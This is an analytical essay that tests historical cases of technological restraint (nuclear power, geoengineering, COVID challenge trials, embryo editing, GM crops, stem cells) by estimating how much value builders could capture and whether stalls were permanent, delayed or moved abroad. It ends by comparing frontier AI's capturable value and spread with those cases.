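We can estimate the temptation to build a technology by multiplying its annual benefit to everyone by the share the builder could keep. We then reduce that amount to account for the chance that the technology fails and for the wait before the payoff, since a dollar in twenty years is worth less than a dollar now. Finally, we subtract the cost of entry, which is what the builder must spend before earning anything.

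**temptation = chance of success × present value of (annual benefit × share kept) − cost of entry**

As in the test of insiders' expectations, these should be the actor's own estimates at the time.

AI Impacts' criterion for a case refers to capturable value, but its two largest figures mostly measure benefits to the world. Its researchers noticed the problem. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) wrote that it was unclear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and called this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

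### Nuclear power: a small figure that someone could keep

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives three estimates of the value given up. The estimate for nuclear power is the lowest, at $1 billion to $10 billion a year in some countries, but its assumptions are the easiest to follow.

For the United States, AI Impacts imagines moving 20% of electricity generation, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. It assumes that under different regulations nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, so the switch would save $16 billion a year.

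The $20 is the weakest part of the calculation. It matches one author's claim that nuclear power could cost as little as $30, compared with $50 for coal. AI Impacts also tries a second method, which starts from $150 for American nuclear power, 80% of it for construction, and supposes that American builders could match South Korea's construction costs, which are a quarter as high. That gives $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal and $40 to $70 for natural gas. If nuclear power replaced gas instead of coal, the direct saving would be marginal.

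Replacing coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution and $30 billion of climate damage a year. A company that built reactors could not charge for either benefit. With the climate damage included, the American total is in the tens of billions of dollars a year, which is above the range in AI Impacts' summary table. That range fits Germany better, where closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths a year, and saved $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

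The German case is a better test of restraint than its modest figure suggests, because the reactors were already working. Keeping them meant no entry cost, no wait and little risk of failure. But politicians made the decision, and the owners, who would have kept any profit, had to accept it.

### Geoengineering: a large figure that nobody could keep

AI Impacts' figure for geoengineering, $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, is for stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a companion study with the same title, assumes that this would avoid most of the cost of climate change. It estimates direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and costs from side effects, such as reduced solar power output, of about $100 billion a year or less. The assumption that injection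 would avoid most of the cost may be generous, since reflecting sunlight would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

The same study estimates what particular actors could gain:

| Actor | Likely net gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide group of countries | Most of the $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year | Reaching an agreement |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year | Too little research to know the risks |
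| A coastal city | Less than it would gain from other defences | Levees cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Marginal | Public backlash and loss of markets |

A large country's gain is therefore between a hundredth and a thousandth of the headline figure. This estimate may be too low, because AI Impacts bases it on what such countries now spend on climate policy and what they expect to gain from that policy. A country that would suffer a tenth of the damage in mid-century could avoid losses of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, although today's ministers will have left office long before then.

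Upfront cost also limits who could be tempted to deploy the particles. Wake Smith, who studies how to deploy them, estimated that covering only the poles would take about $15 billion in extra upfront spending, including two new airports in South America. Only the largest economies could afford that, according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) concluded that only the United States and China could deploy at scale over other countries' objections, according to the Salata Institute's *New paper*.

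### How geoengineering stalled

Scientists were the first to hold back research on geoengineering. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on the subject, because most climate researchers considered it taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year.

Outdoor experiments were harder to start. SPICE, the British project, planned to pump water up a hose to a tethered balloon to test equipment that might one day deliver particles. The team postponed the test, then cancelled it in spring 2012. SCoPEx, the Harvard project, began planning in 2017 with money from billionaires and private foundations. Its first flight, over northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. Harvard put the flight on hold after the letter from Swedish environmentalists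 and the Saami, an indigenous people of the region. It abandoned the project in 2024.

The researchers who gave up these experiments lost data, publications and years of work. They and the committee that advised them would have received almost none of the trillions of dollars. The cancellations show that campaigners can stop university scientists, but not that anyone gave up a large amount of money.

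Korzekwa argues that the lack of deployment so far is unsurprising, because warming has not yet done much harm and the particles would work within months or years. This doesn't explain the lack of research, which is cheap and would let governments find out whether they had a usable option. The restraint on research is therefore the more impressive part of the case.

### When companies tried to sell cooling

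People began trying to profit from geoengineering in 2022, which makes it possible to check whether the restraint lasted.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". It claims that each gram offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year, according to Green Prophet's *Make Sunsets is launching geo-engineered cooling credits with VC money*. Its first launches, in Mexico, released less than 10 grams of sulphur per flight, while an airliner emits about 100 grams a minute. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023. The company continued operating, but Kloosterman (2026) reported in December, in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, that it had 13 months of cash left.

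AI Impacts wrote in March 2023 that nobody was doing outdoor experiments. By then Make Sunsets had launched its balloons, and an independent researcher in Britain had secretly released particles twice with equipment that cost less than $1,000. These flights produced few measurements of scientific value, but they show that a norm among universities does not bind people outside them.

Stardust Solutions, led by Israeli physicists, is a more serious venture. It raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million and making it the field's largest recipient of funding, according to SRM360. It is developing a silica particle and a system for spreading it. In a 2023 investor presentation, Stardust projected $200 million a year from government contracts by 2030, according to Slashdot's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*. It projected about $1.5 billion a year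 for full deployment, perhaps in 2035. Stardust has since said that the presentation is out of date, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*.

The projection is still useful as a rough measure of how much value a company could capture. Even if everything had gone to plan, Stardust's revenue would have been 0.015% to 0.15% of the benefit AI Impacts estimates. It would also have been about equal to the direct cost of the work, as one would expect of a contractor that sells only to governments.

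Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia Business School, does not think it is reasonable to expect a government to buy Stardust or its patents for a billion dollars, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. Wagner also warned that venture capital could "drive the timelines", as Temple reported in *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*. Stardust's chief executive says the company will not deploy until governments authorise it, according to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*.

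Opposition has grown along with the money. Many American state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage. A government seeking that advantage might value the technology at much more than $10 billion a year.

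Research resumed once investors saw a possible return, but large-scale deployment has not begun. The restraint on deployment has not yet been seriously tested, because companies can't earn much from deployment until a government decides to buy.

### Challenge trials

AI Impacts estimates that not using challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The two ranges match exactly if each life is valued at $10 million, which is roughly the value American agencies use. The dollar figure may therefore be the deaths converted to money, in which case adding the two would count the same loss twice. But lost economic output could also explain a dollar figure of that size.

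The number of lives depends mainly on how much time a challenge trial would have saved. The Prindle Institute cites an estimate that these trials could have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The estimate evidently counts 720,000 years of life for each month gained. If each death means ten years of life lost, this is 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, close to AI Impacts' range.

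But eight months is hard to believe. Pfizer began its later-stage trials on 27 July 2020 and received American authorisation on 11 December, according to The Actuary's *Human Challenge Studies*. Even a challenge trial that replaced this whole stage and took no time would have saved only four and a half months. Researchers would also have needed to prepare a strain of the virus and find a safe dose before testing any vaccine. Vaccines were scarce in early 2021, so earlier approval would have helped less if factories could not also have produced doses earlier. *This was the fastest vaccine rollout ever* includes a deliberately conservative model in which earlier approval could have saved more than ten thousand lives.

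The manufacturers could have kept little of this value. Korzekwa points out that demand for vaccines was not changing quickly, so Pfizer and Moderna could sell about as many doses a few months later. Being first might have won a company some orders from its rivals, and cheaper trials would be worth something to an industry that spends billions of dollars a year on them, but neither gain comes close to a trillion dollars.

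The ethics boards that review medical research had even less to gain. Korzekwa argues that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit for approving something that works and seldom complain when they refuse. This makes the case weak evidence that people resist temptation, but good evidence that a society can hold back a valuable technology by giving the decision to people who would not profit from it.

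Governments were losing enormous sums to the pandemic, so they had the strongest reason to try human challenge trials. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts, by Johnson & Johnson, the US National Institutes of Health and a British group. Only the British group went ahead, infecting its first volunteers in March 2021, after vaccination had begun.

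Researchers never stopped running challenge trials altogether. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens. The research firm hVIVO, which took part in the British COVID-19 study, runs them as a business. *Why I Chose to Get E. Coli* (Morrison, 2025) describes volunteering for a recent one. The restraint mostly applies to dangerous diseases without a reliable cure, so a collection that lists "challenge trials" without this qualification exaggerates what people gave up.

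### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as an uninvestigated case and does not estimate its value.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls, in November 2018. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the work as reckless, partly because safe ways already existed to keep the father's infection from reaching the children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries prohibit the procedure, and since late 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it.

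The medical market for embryo editing is limited because parents usually have a substitute. When both parents carry one copy of a faulty gene for a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, on average three in four of their embryos will not develop the disease. A clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing offers something new mainly to couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, for example because both have the disease. If 1,000 such couples a year each paid $100,000 (both numbers are invented), revenue would be $100 million a year, which would have to cover years of safety research and any lawsuits.

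Editing embryos to lower the risk of common diseases, or to change traits such as height or intelligence, could be worth far more. Many parents might pay a clinic directly for this, so the builder's share would be larger than for geoengineering. But these traits depend on many genes, and nobody has shown that editing so many at once in an embryo is safe. The most lucrative uses are therefore still years away, and restraint so far has mainly blocked less lucrative ones.

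Investors have started to bet on the larger market. By late 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working on embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million, but none of the three had announced a pregnancy. As with geoengineering, the prospect of profit revived research before there was any large-scale use. The law is a more direct obstacle here, though, because an embryo-editing company only needs a government to permit the sale, not to be its customer as Stardust does.

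### A worked comparison

In this example, two imaginary technologies would each pay their builder for 20 years, and the builder discounts future money at 10% a year. At that rate, a dollar in three years is worth 75 cents today and a dollar in fifteen years is worth 24 cents. When the payments start, all 20 years of them are worth about 8.5 times one year's payment.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
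|---|---|---|
| Annual benefit to society | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Share the builder keeps | 0.1% | 20% |
| Builder's annual gain | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Wait before payments start | 15 years | 3 years |
| Chance of success | 20% | 50% |
| Cost of entry | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **Temptation to the builder** | **−$0.6 billion** | **$11.8 billion** |
| Expected net value to society | $407 billion | $63 billion |

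For technology A, the calculation is 20% × $1 billion × 8.5 × 0.24, or about $0.4 billion, minus the $1 billion cost of entry. A company would lose money on average by building it, so ethics or protest would not be needed to explain its absence. Technology B is worth a fiftieth as much to society each year, but a company that refused it would give up almost $12 billion.

The builder's share is the number to check first, because a small change in it can determine whether a technology is worth building. A builder who kept 0.25% of the benefit from technology A, instead of 0.1%, would roughly break even. At 3.1%, technology A would be as attractive as technology B.

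## Telling a permanent stop from a delay or a move abroad

A company that cannot build a technology in one country can often build it in another and keep most of the profit. In that case, a list that counts the first country's decision as a stop exaggerates what the world gave up. A ban may also last only a year or two, delaying the technology rather than stopping it.

The same technology can be classed as stopped, moved abroad or delayed, depending on the evidence used. Genetically modified (GM) crops have stopped, judging by German farms, but they have moved to the United States, judging by where a German company put the headquarters of its crop research. European law on gene-edited plants, a newer kind of GM crop, suggests a delay that should end in 2028. Each classification is right for one place, one stage of the technology and one date.

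### GM crops in Europe

Anyone who wants to test a GM plant outdoors in the EU must first notify the national authorities, so trials are easy to count. The EU approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998 and then approved no more for years. Notifications fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, an article the campaign group GMWatch took from Nature Biotechnology.

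It is hard to tell whether Europe's lost GM trials moved abroad. Europe was running 193 fewer trials a year than at its peak, while the United States had 900 to 1,100 notifications a year. All the lost trials could have moved to the United States without taking the American total outside its usual range. But two-thirds of large companies in the field had cancelled at least one GM research project, so some of the work probably never happened anywhere.

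The halt in approvals ended, but the trials recovered only briefly. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, reports a further fall of 89% in the eight years to 2018, to about ten notifications a year. He attributes this partly to EU law and vandalism at trial sites. Dating the stall by the official moratorium would therefore greatly understate its length.

European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize. According to the French food safety agency Anses, they planted about 121,000 hectares of it in 2018 but only about 70,000 in 2024, nearly all in Spain. The 2024 area was 0.03% of the world's GM area, which was 209.8 million hectares according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025). AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports that the world total reached a record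 216 million hectares in 2025, when China's GM area grew by 79%.

Europe still uses GM crops, mainly as animal feed. By 2018 the EU had granted 199 approvals for GM plants in food and feed, but only three for growing them, by Ichim's count. In 2025 the EU imported 11.7 million tonnes of soybean meal from Brazil, according to S&P Global, and nearly all Brazilian soybeans are GM. If a hectare yields 3.5 tonnes of beans and four-fifths of their weight becomes meal, the beans for that meal took about 4.2 million hectares to grow, about 60 times the EU's own GM area. This estimate is somewhat too high because some shipments are certified GM-free and the same beans also produce oil.

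A single company decision can combine a stop and a move. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina, with the loss of about 140 jobs in the unit, according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012). It kept research sites in Belgium and Berlin. It also stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*.

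In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that gene-edited plants come under the rules for GM crops. In June 2026 the EU adopted new rules for plants whose own DNA has small targeted changes, or that carry genes from species they could breed with naturally. The new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Plants with simpler changes will count as conventional once officials have verified them, while those with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Older kinds of GM crop will stay under the old rules. Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe, including Britain, since 2016. If farmers start planting the plants with simpler changes in 2028, the delay will have been about ten years.

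### A coding rule

One label per technology loses most of this information. A better rule is to give each technology a separate entry for each place and each stage (research, testing, production and use), and to record three things in every entry:

1. **Local change.** How far did activity fall below what it would have been without the restriction?
2. **Relocation.** What share of the missing activity took place elsewhere because of the restriction?
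3. **Duration.** When did the fall begin, and when did it end? If it has not ended, give the date of the last check.

Here is how the rule applies to GM crops in the EU.

| Stage | Local change | Relocation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trials | Down 76% by 2001, then a partial recovery and a second fall | Unknown | From 1998, continuing in 2018 |
| Growing older GM crops | Almost none outside Spain and Portugal | Unknown, probably small | From 1998, continuing in 2024 |
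| Growing gene-edited crops | Almost none | Unknown | From 2018 until at least 2028 |
| Use as feed | Little or none | None needed | No stall |

Relocation is the hardest of the three outcomes to identify, because activity in another country counts only if the restriction caused it. American and Brazilian farmers grow enormous quantities of GM crops, but they would have grown most of them even if Europe had not restricted the technology.

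Readers who need a one-word label for a case can derive it from the entries. For example, they might call a case "relocated" if at least half of the missing activity moved, and "delayed" if local activity has returned to the level expected without the restriction. Publishing the entries lets readers choose different cut-offs.

### Nuclear power

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who researched its three full case studies, imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. He admits in a footnote that this is not quite fair, because the 45 years run from the start of construction at one plant to the end of construction at another. For 35 years, from 1978 to 2013, no American company began a reactor that it later finished. The longest gap between reactors entering service was 20 years, from 1996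 to 2016, because one reactor begun in 1973 took more than four decades to complete.

The reactors already built have supplied about a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s. The stall therefore lasted 45, 35, 20 or zero years, depending on which stage is measured. The figure of zero, for electricity supply, is misleading because in 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 56% of the country's electricity by 2000.

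Whether Germany's halt to nuclear power looks like a delay or a permanent stop depends on when the case is recorded. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a gradual phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then suspended the extension for three months in March 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Someone compiling cases that April would have recorded a three-month pause. By that summer the government had replaced the pause with a new phase-out, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

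Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster, and voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011. But Italy imports a lot of electricity from France, which generates most of its power in reactors. As with GM feed, the country refused to produce nuclear power but still used it.

Several governments have reversed course on nuclear power. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, Italy's government approved a bill to allow new reactors, and American regulators cleared a closed plant in Michigan to operate again. A collection of case studies written in 2015 would have listed most of these as stops.

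Nuclear reactor construction has shifted to Asia. China had three reactors in 2000 and more than 55 by 2025, when it was building nearly half of the 60 or so under construction worldwide. China built them to meet its own demand for electricity, and a power station in Guangdong cannot replace one in Bavaria, so this expansion was not a relocation of plants from elsewhere. The industry's leadership did move, since almost all reactors begun in recent years are Chinese or Russian designs.

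### Stem-cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the US government would pay for research only on existing human embryonic stem cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves). Scientists could still legally create and study new lines with private or state money. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

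This case has unusually good data because scientific papers list their authors' addresses. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 leading papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for leading papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not affected by the new policy. The comparison suggests that American stem-cell output fell 35% to 40% below what it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007, led by researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators.

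By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. The American share of 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010 was 34%, the same as for RNA interference. Both findings can be true. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major study in 1998, so even a severe early shortfall would barely change the total for the whole period.

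The restriction affected one stage much more than the rest. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separates papers on creating new cell lines, which the policy targeted directly, from papers on using them. The American share of papers on creating cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while the shares of China, South Korea and Britain rose. Over the same period, the American share of all the research rose from 22% to 30%. The fall is based on very few papers, though. The percentages would fit a change from 2 out of 8 papers to 5 out of 36, with a paper counted once for each country involved.

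Much of the relocation was within the United States. In 2007 state governments provided $250 million for the research, and California came to produce 30% of the country's papers. Output declined in states that never funded the research. American scientists also worked more with foreign partners. Vakili and colleagues report that they collaborated with scientists in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in similar fields.

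Fewer scientists seem to have emigrated than people feared. In surveys reported in Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, scientists strongly preferred permissive states and were relatively mobile, especially those in restrictive states. American stem-cell scientists were also more likely than other biomedical researchers to receive job offers elsewhere, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). But preferences and offers don't show that scientists actually moved, and the addresses on their papers show only a brief rise in moves abroad in 2003, too small to distinguish from chance.

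Stricter national rules seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding limits. Germany banned the creation of cell lines but let scientists import older ones, according to *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*. In Vakili and colleagues' data, Germany, Japan, France and the other restrictive countries produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of papers on RNA interference.

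A rise in permissive countries' share of research does not show that research moved there. Shares add up to 100%, so when one country's share falls, another's must rise, even if nobody has moved and the world is doing less research overall. To detect relocation, we need the amount of research in each country and an estimate of what it would have been without the restriction.

### Measuring relocation

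Economists face the same problem with climate policy. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes, but factories abroad emit 30 tonnes more as a result, 30% of the cut has leaked. The same measure works for technologies:

**leakage rate = extra activity elsewhere caused by the restriction ÷ activity lost at home**

To find out whether police patrols merely push burglars into the next street, criminologists compare the patrolled streets with nearby streets and with a similar area too far away for the patrols to affect. If burglary rises nearby but not in the distant area, it has probably moved. The same comparison would work for local bans on data centres, since a developer refused in one town may build in the next.

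Preventing burglary in one area sometimes reduces it in nearby streets too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A restriction on technology can likewise reduce activity outside the place that imposed it. Korzekwa's essay for AI Impacts suggests how this could have happened with nuclear power. Reactors were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970. With fewer reactors to learn from, the industry cut its costs more slowly, which may have discouraged building even in countries with no new restrictions.

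A restriction can also increase world activity. This happens if newcomers do more work than the restricted country gave up, which puts the leakage rate above 100%. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance made stem cells and related medicine a strategic field to enter.

### What a regional stop costs the world

Suppose a region that does 40% of the world's work on a technology stops for ten years, and 75% of that work moves elsewhere.

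**fall in world activity = region's share × (1 − leakage rate)**

This gives 40% × 25%, or 10%. Over the ten years the world does nine years' worth of work, so it loses about one year of progress. Recording the case as a ten-year stop would exaggerate its effect on the world tenfold.

The calculation assumes that the work moves at once and is just as productive in its new location, that progress is proportional to the amount of work, and that other regions otherwise carry on as before. It also assumes that the region would have kept its 40% share. The table shows what happens if we change some of these assumptions.

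| Assumption | Years of progress lost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.0 |
| No work moves | 4.0 |
| The work takes two years to move | 1.6 |
| Moved work is half as productive | 2.5 |
| The work takes two years to move and is then half as productive | 2.8 |
| Other regions' own work slows by 20% without the leader | 2.2 |
| Progress grows with the square root of the amount of work | 0.5 |

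Even if no work moves abroad, the ban delays the technology worldwide by four years rather than ten, because other regions continue working on it. A regional ban can delay worldwide progress by its full length only if every other region depends on the banning region or copies its decision.

These figures measure the delay to the whole world. People in the region may wait the full ten years for a product if they can't import it, or no time if they can.

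### Whether moved work is as good

Heninger thinks that restrictions in a leading country set a technology back worldwide by more than that country's share of the work would suggest. In most industries, he argues, one or a few cities do most of the innovation. These clusters need skilled people, capital, stable laws and a prospect of profit, and they take a long time to build. If regulation destroys one, it typically does not reappear in another country. Once a technology exists, though, other countries can copy its designs and see that it is worth having. He concludes that preventing innovation is "much easier" than stopping the spread of an existing technology.

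His best evidence is from nuclear power. China's small pebble-bed reactor, which holds its fuel in balls, began producing power in 2021. It is based on a German demonstration reactor that closed in 1988. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which uses liquid salt to carry fuel and heat, follows an American one that closed in 1969 and produces less than a third as much heat as that reactor did. The work did eventually move abroad, but after gaps of more than 30 and 50 years. This doesn't prove that regulation caused the gaps, because ordinary water-cooled reactors were already working well and utilities had little reason to try anything else.

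Nuclear weapons fit the same pattern. By Heninger's count, only the United States and France developed them independently, though he is unsure about Israel. He also points out that Russia and China relaxed some rules to approve COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, and that their vaccines were less effective. He attributes the difference to the West's lead in medical research. Skipping some of the testing could also have contributed.

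Stem cells are not a clear counterexample, even though other countries took up the restricted work within a few years. An American team had already shown how to create the cell lines in 1998, so those countries were extending a known method, which Heninger says is easy. The quality of the new work varied. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk alarmed American researchers by announcing cell lines matched to individual patients, but his claim turned out to be fraudulent. One fraud is weak evidence about the average quality, though, and much of the other work was sound.

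A proper test would need restrictions that came before a breakthrough, but nobody can list the inventions that would have followed without them. Heninger suggests that some technologies may not exist because the US government broke up the telephone monopoly that funded Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. This is plausible but impossible to check. His claim is therefore better supported for slow, expensive technologies that need large facilities than as a general rule.

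### How long stalls last

Some stalls are short because the people involved want to resume. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

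The moratorium lasted seven months if we count to the conference, or two years if we count to the guidelines. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the scientists who called for it had a specific question and a meeting at which to settle it.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) lists the recombinant DNA moratorium and the 2014 American pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous as moratoriums that ended quickly. It contrasts them with moratoriums that became open-ended bans, such as those on human cloning and on changing the DNA of embryos. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium shows that even a pause with a fixed end date can become permanent.

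Another of his open-ended examples needs correcting. He describes the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests as later becoming law in the 1963 treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The moratorium therefore failed after three years, and the treaty began a separate stall. Recording both as a single entry running from 1958 would hide that failure.

Whether a case counts as a short pause or a permanent ban also depends on when the list was made. A ban that has lasted 15 years may end next year or continue for another century. Leaving out such unfinished cases makes stalls look shorter than they are, because the longest ones are the most likely to be ongoing.

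Suppose there are five stalls. Three ended after 1, 3 and 20 years, and two are still continuing after 15 and 30 years. The three finished stalls lasted 8 years on average. Counting the other two as if they had just ended raises the average to 13.8 years, which is still too low because both will last longer than they have so far.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Each time a stall ends, we multiply the estimated share still stalled by the fraction of cases still under observation that stayed stalled.

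| Years since the stall began | Cases observed for at least this long | What happens | Estimated share still stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One ends | 4/5 = 80% |
| 3 | 4 | One ends | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 15 | 3 | One is continuing at the last check | 60% |
| 20 | 2 | One ends | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 30 | 1 | One is continuing at the last check | 30% |

The estimated median stall lasts 20 years, the point at which the share of stalls still ongoing first falls below half. That is two and a half times the average length of the stalls that have ended.

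With only five cases, this estimate is fragile. If the 20-year stall had also been unfinished, the share would never have fallen below 60%, and we could say only that the median was probably more than 30 years. The method also assumes that the unfinished cases were no more or less likely to end soon than the others. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the 15-year ban was about to expire.

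The way a compiler finds cases can also bias the sample. A stall that lasts 20 years is 20 times as likely to be under way in any given year as one that lasts a single year, so a compiler who starts from the bans now in force will find far too many long ones. Listing every stall that began in a chosen period, such as 1950 to 2000, avoids this bias, provided the list includes those that ended within months.

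## How frontier AI compares with the cases in value and spread

Even a fair sample of past stalls would be a poor guide to AI if AI differed from those technologies in the features that make restraint easy or hard. The table below compares frontier AI in late 2026 with six technologies from the case collections, each at the time people were trying to restrict it. The entries are rough judgements, and specialists would probably change some.

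| Technology | Capturable value | Speed of payoff | Capable actors | Ease of copying | Visible facilities | Military value | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Very high | Months | A handful, with others months behind | High | Yes, but their use is hard to see | High | Existing models, in part |
| Nuclear weapons | None for companies, high for states | Years | 10 to 20 states | Low | Yes | Very high | An ally's protection |
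| Nuclear power | Moderate | Many years | Dozens of states | Low | Yes | Indirect | Coal and gas |
| GM crops | Moderate | Years | A few large companies | High | Yes | None | Conventional crops |
| Geoengineering | Low for companies, moderate for large countries | Ten years or more | A few large economies | Moderate | Yes | Uncertain | Cutting emissions, sea defences |
| Heritable gene editing | Low so far | Years | Many laboratories | High | No | None | Embryo testing |
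| CFCs | Moderate | Already paying | Several large companies | High | Partly | Low | Yes, by the late 1980s |

None of the six cases closely matches frontier AI. Like AI, nuclear weapons have great military value and need large facilities, but no company could sell them to the public. CFCs were profitable and easy to make, but DuPont had replacements to sell. Most of the precedents for restraint are weaker because AI is so valuable and can be copied quickly, but its need for scarce chips and large sites makes the nuclear cases more relevant.

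### What the builders stand to gain

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was reportedly running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). If Anthropic's quarterly figure is annualized, the two companies' combined revenue is about $118 billion a year. Stardust, the geoengineering company, hoped for $1.5 billion a year from full deployment.

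Revenue is a poor measure of the value Anthropic and OpenAI can capture, because neither keeps much of it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. AI builders' gains are mostly expected future profits, and share prices are the best available guide to them.

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An investor who wanted a 10% return would pay that much for a steady profit of $175 billion a year, about two and a half times Anthropic's current annual revenue. Some fear a bubble, but a temptation depends on what people expect to gain, even if they turn out to be wrong.

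The closest comparison among the older cases is probably German nuclear power. In 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives, which by Harrison's figure promised energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, and it reversed the decision a year later. So a government can take away very large expected profits from companies that want to keep them. But Anthropic's valuation is more than 15 times that amount, and Anthropic is only one of several developers.

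AI also makes money much sooner than most of the other technologies did. Maas thought that a long wait with no profitable products along the way had contributed to past restraint. AI developers sell each model while they work on the next, and the sales help fund later models. In AI Impacts' 2023 essay on the lessons of its case studies, Korzekwa predicted that AI's value would be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and that prediction has held up well so far.

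The rest of society may benefit from AI later than the companies that sell it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people adopting those products and changing how they work. He sees a big gap between models and useful products. If he is right, a government that slowed AI now would give up less in the short run than the companies' revenue suggests.

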